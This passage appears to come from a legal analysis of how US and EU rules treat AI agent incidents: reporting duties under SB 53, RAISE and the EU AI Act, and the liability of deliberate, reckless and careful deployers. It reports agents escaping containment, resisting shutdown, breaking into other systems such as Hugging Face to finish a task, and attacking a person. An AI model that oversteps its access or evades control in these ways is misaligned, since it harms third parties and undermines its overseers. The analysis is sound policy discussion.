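The US agencies would count this as a control incident only if neither the operator nor the writer of the email directed the payment, which investigators may never establish. SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply, even if the agent runs on a frontier model, because nobody was hurt and the $2 million loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. In the EU, the model's provider would have to decide whether the loss was serious harm to property or the email amounted to a serious breach. The manufacturer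 knows the most about what happened but has no duty under the AI-specific rules for frontier models.

| Rule | Contained escape | Deliberate release | Disputed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' practices | Control incident; voluntary report by the laboratory | Outside the definition while the AI obeys | Depends on the cause |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Reportable by the developer if the deception clause applies | Reportable by the model's developer only if the model is large enough and the harm grave | Almost certainly not reportable |
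| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Loss-of-control scenario; no duty to report | The same, if the AI breaks its designers' rules or resists shutdown; no duty to report | The same, unless the designers and operators intended it; no duty to report |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably reportable by the provider, with doubt about internal models | Reportable by the provider of a covered model once it knows its model was involved | Perhaps reportable by the provider |

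A developer unsure of the cause may fear that a report will count as an admission of fault. According to Berman and Oberfield, New York's law lets a company that reports distinguish what it controlled from what others controlled. In both states, members of the public can also report incidents, so the manufacturer could at least volunteer what it knows.

### Who has to pay

These reporting rules do little for victims who want compensation. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). IRMI, an insurance information publisher, notes that private citizens can't sue under the RAISE Act either. Victims have to rely on the general law, which treats deliberate, reckless and careful deployers very differently.

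The man who sent his agent to rob strangers is the simplest case. He has committed crimes, and he owes his victims compensation for harm he meant to cause. He is not helped by the fact that the agent went further than he expected. Robert Morris argued that he had never intended his worm to do damage, but the appeals court held in 1991 that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Showing that he could no longer stop the agent wouldn't help the man either, since he chose to release it.

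A company is reckless if it knows that its agents sometimes break into other people's systems and runs them without proper safeguards anyway. Its victims can sue for the damage, and in many American states a court can add punitive damages. Criminal liability is less likely, because the main federal hacking offences require intentional access to a computer and nobody at the company intended the break-in. Prosecutors might argue that people who are almost certain an agent will break into a system intend the break-in, but that argument is largely untested for AI agents.

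A careful company generally owes nothing under the law of negligence, even if its agent does great damage. American courts sometimes judge care by a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is how much the precaution would reduce the chance of the loss. Suppose better monitoring costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million break-in from 5% to 1%. It saves $4 million on average, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. A company that installs it and suffers the break-in anyway is merely unlucky.

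Nobody can estimate these quantities well for a new kind of agent, so courts are likely to look at what others in the industry do. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the US agencies' practices to become the benchmark, even though they are voluntary. Law firms have a financial interest in this prediction because they advise companies on such benchmarks, but it is plausible. One of the practices is to design security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. After October 2026, a laboratory will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an agent doing so.

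An employer usually has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of work, even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If a human tester had broken into Hugging Face to finish a task, the tester's employer might have been liable without being at fault. This rule doesn't directly apply to AI agents because they are not persons in law, and courts have yet to decide whether a similar rule should. Until they do, a careful company may owe less for an agent's actions than for the same actions by an employee.

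Companies might also argue that the agent's own decision, not their conduct, caused the harm. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they were careless or that the harm was foreseeable. So a company in California gains little by claiming that its agent acted on its own, though it may gain a good deal by showing that an outsider gave the agent its orders.

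The EU has gone further for some victims with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. But only individuals can claim, and not for property they use purely for work, so a company like Hugging Face would have to sue under other laws. In the United States, its claim could fail because negligence law often gives no compensation for purely financial losses.

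When nobody can establish who instructed an agent, the burden of proof may decide the case. In a civil claim, the victim normally has to show that her account is more likely than not to be true. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent that attacked him acted alone. On that estimate, he could not prove that its operator ordered or wrote the attack, and would have to argue that the operator was careless in letting the agent run. An operator who did order an attack, but hid the instructions or kept no record of them, might therefore be treated as merely careless.
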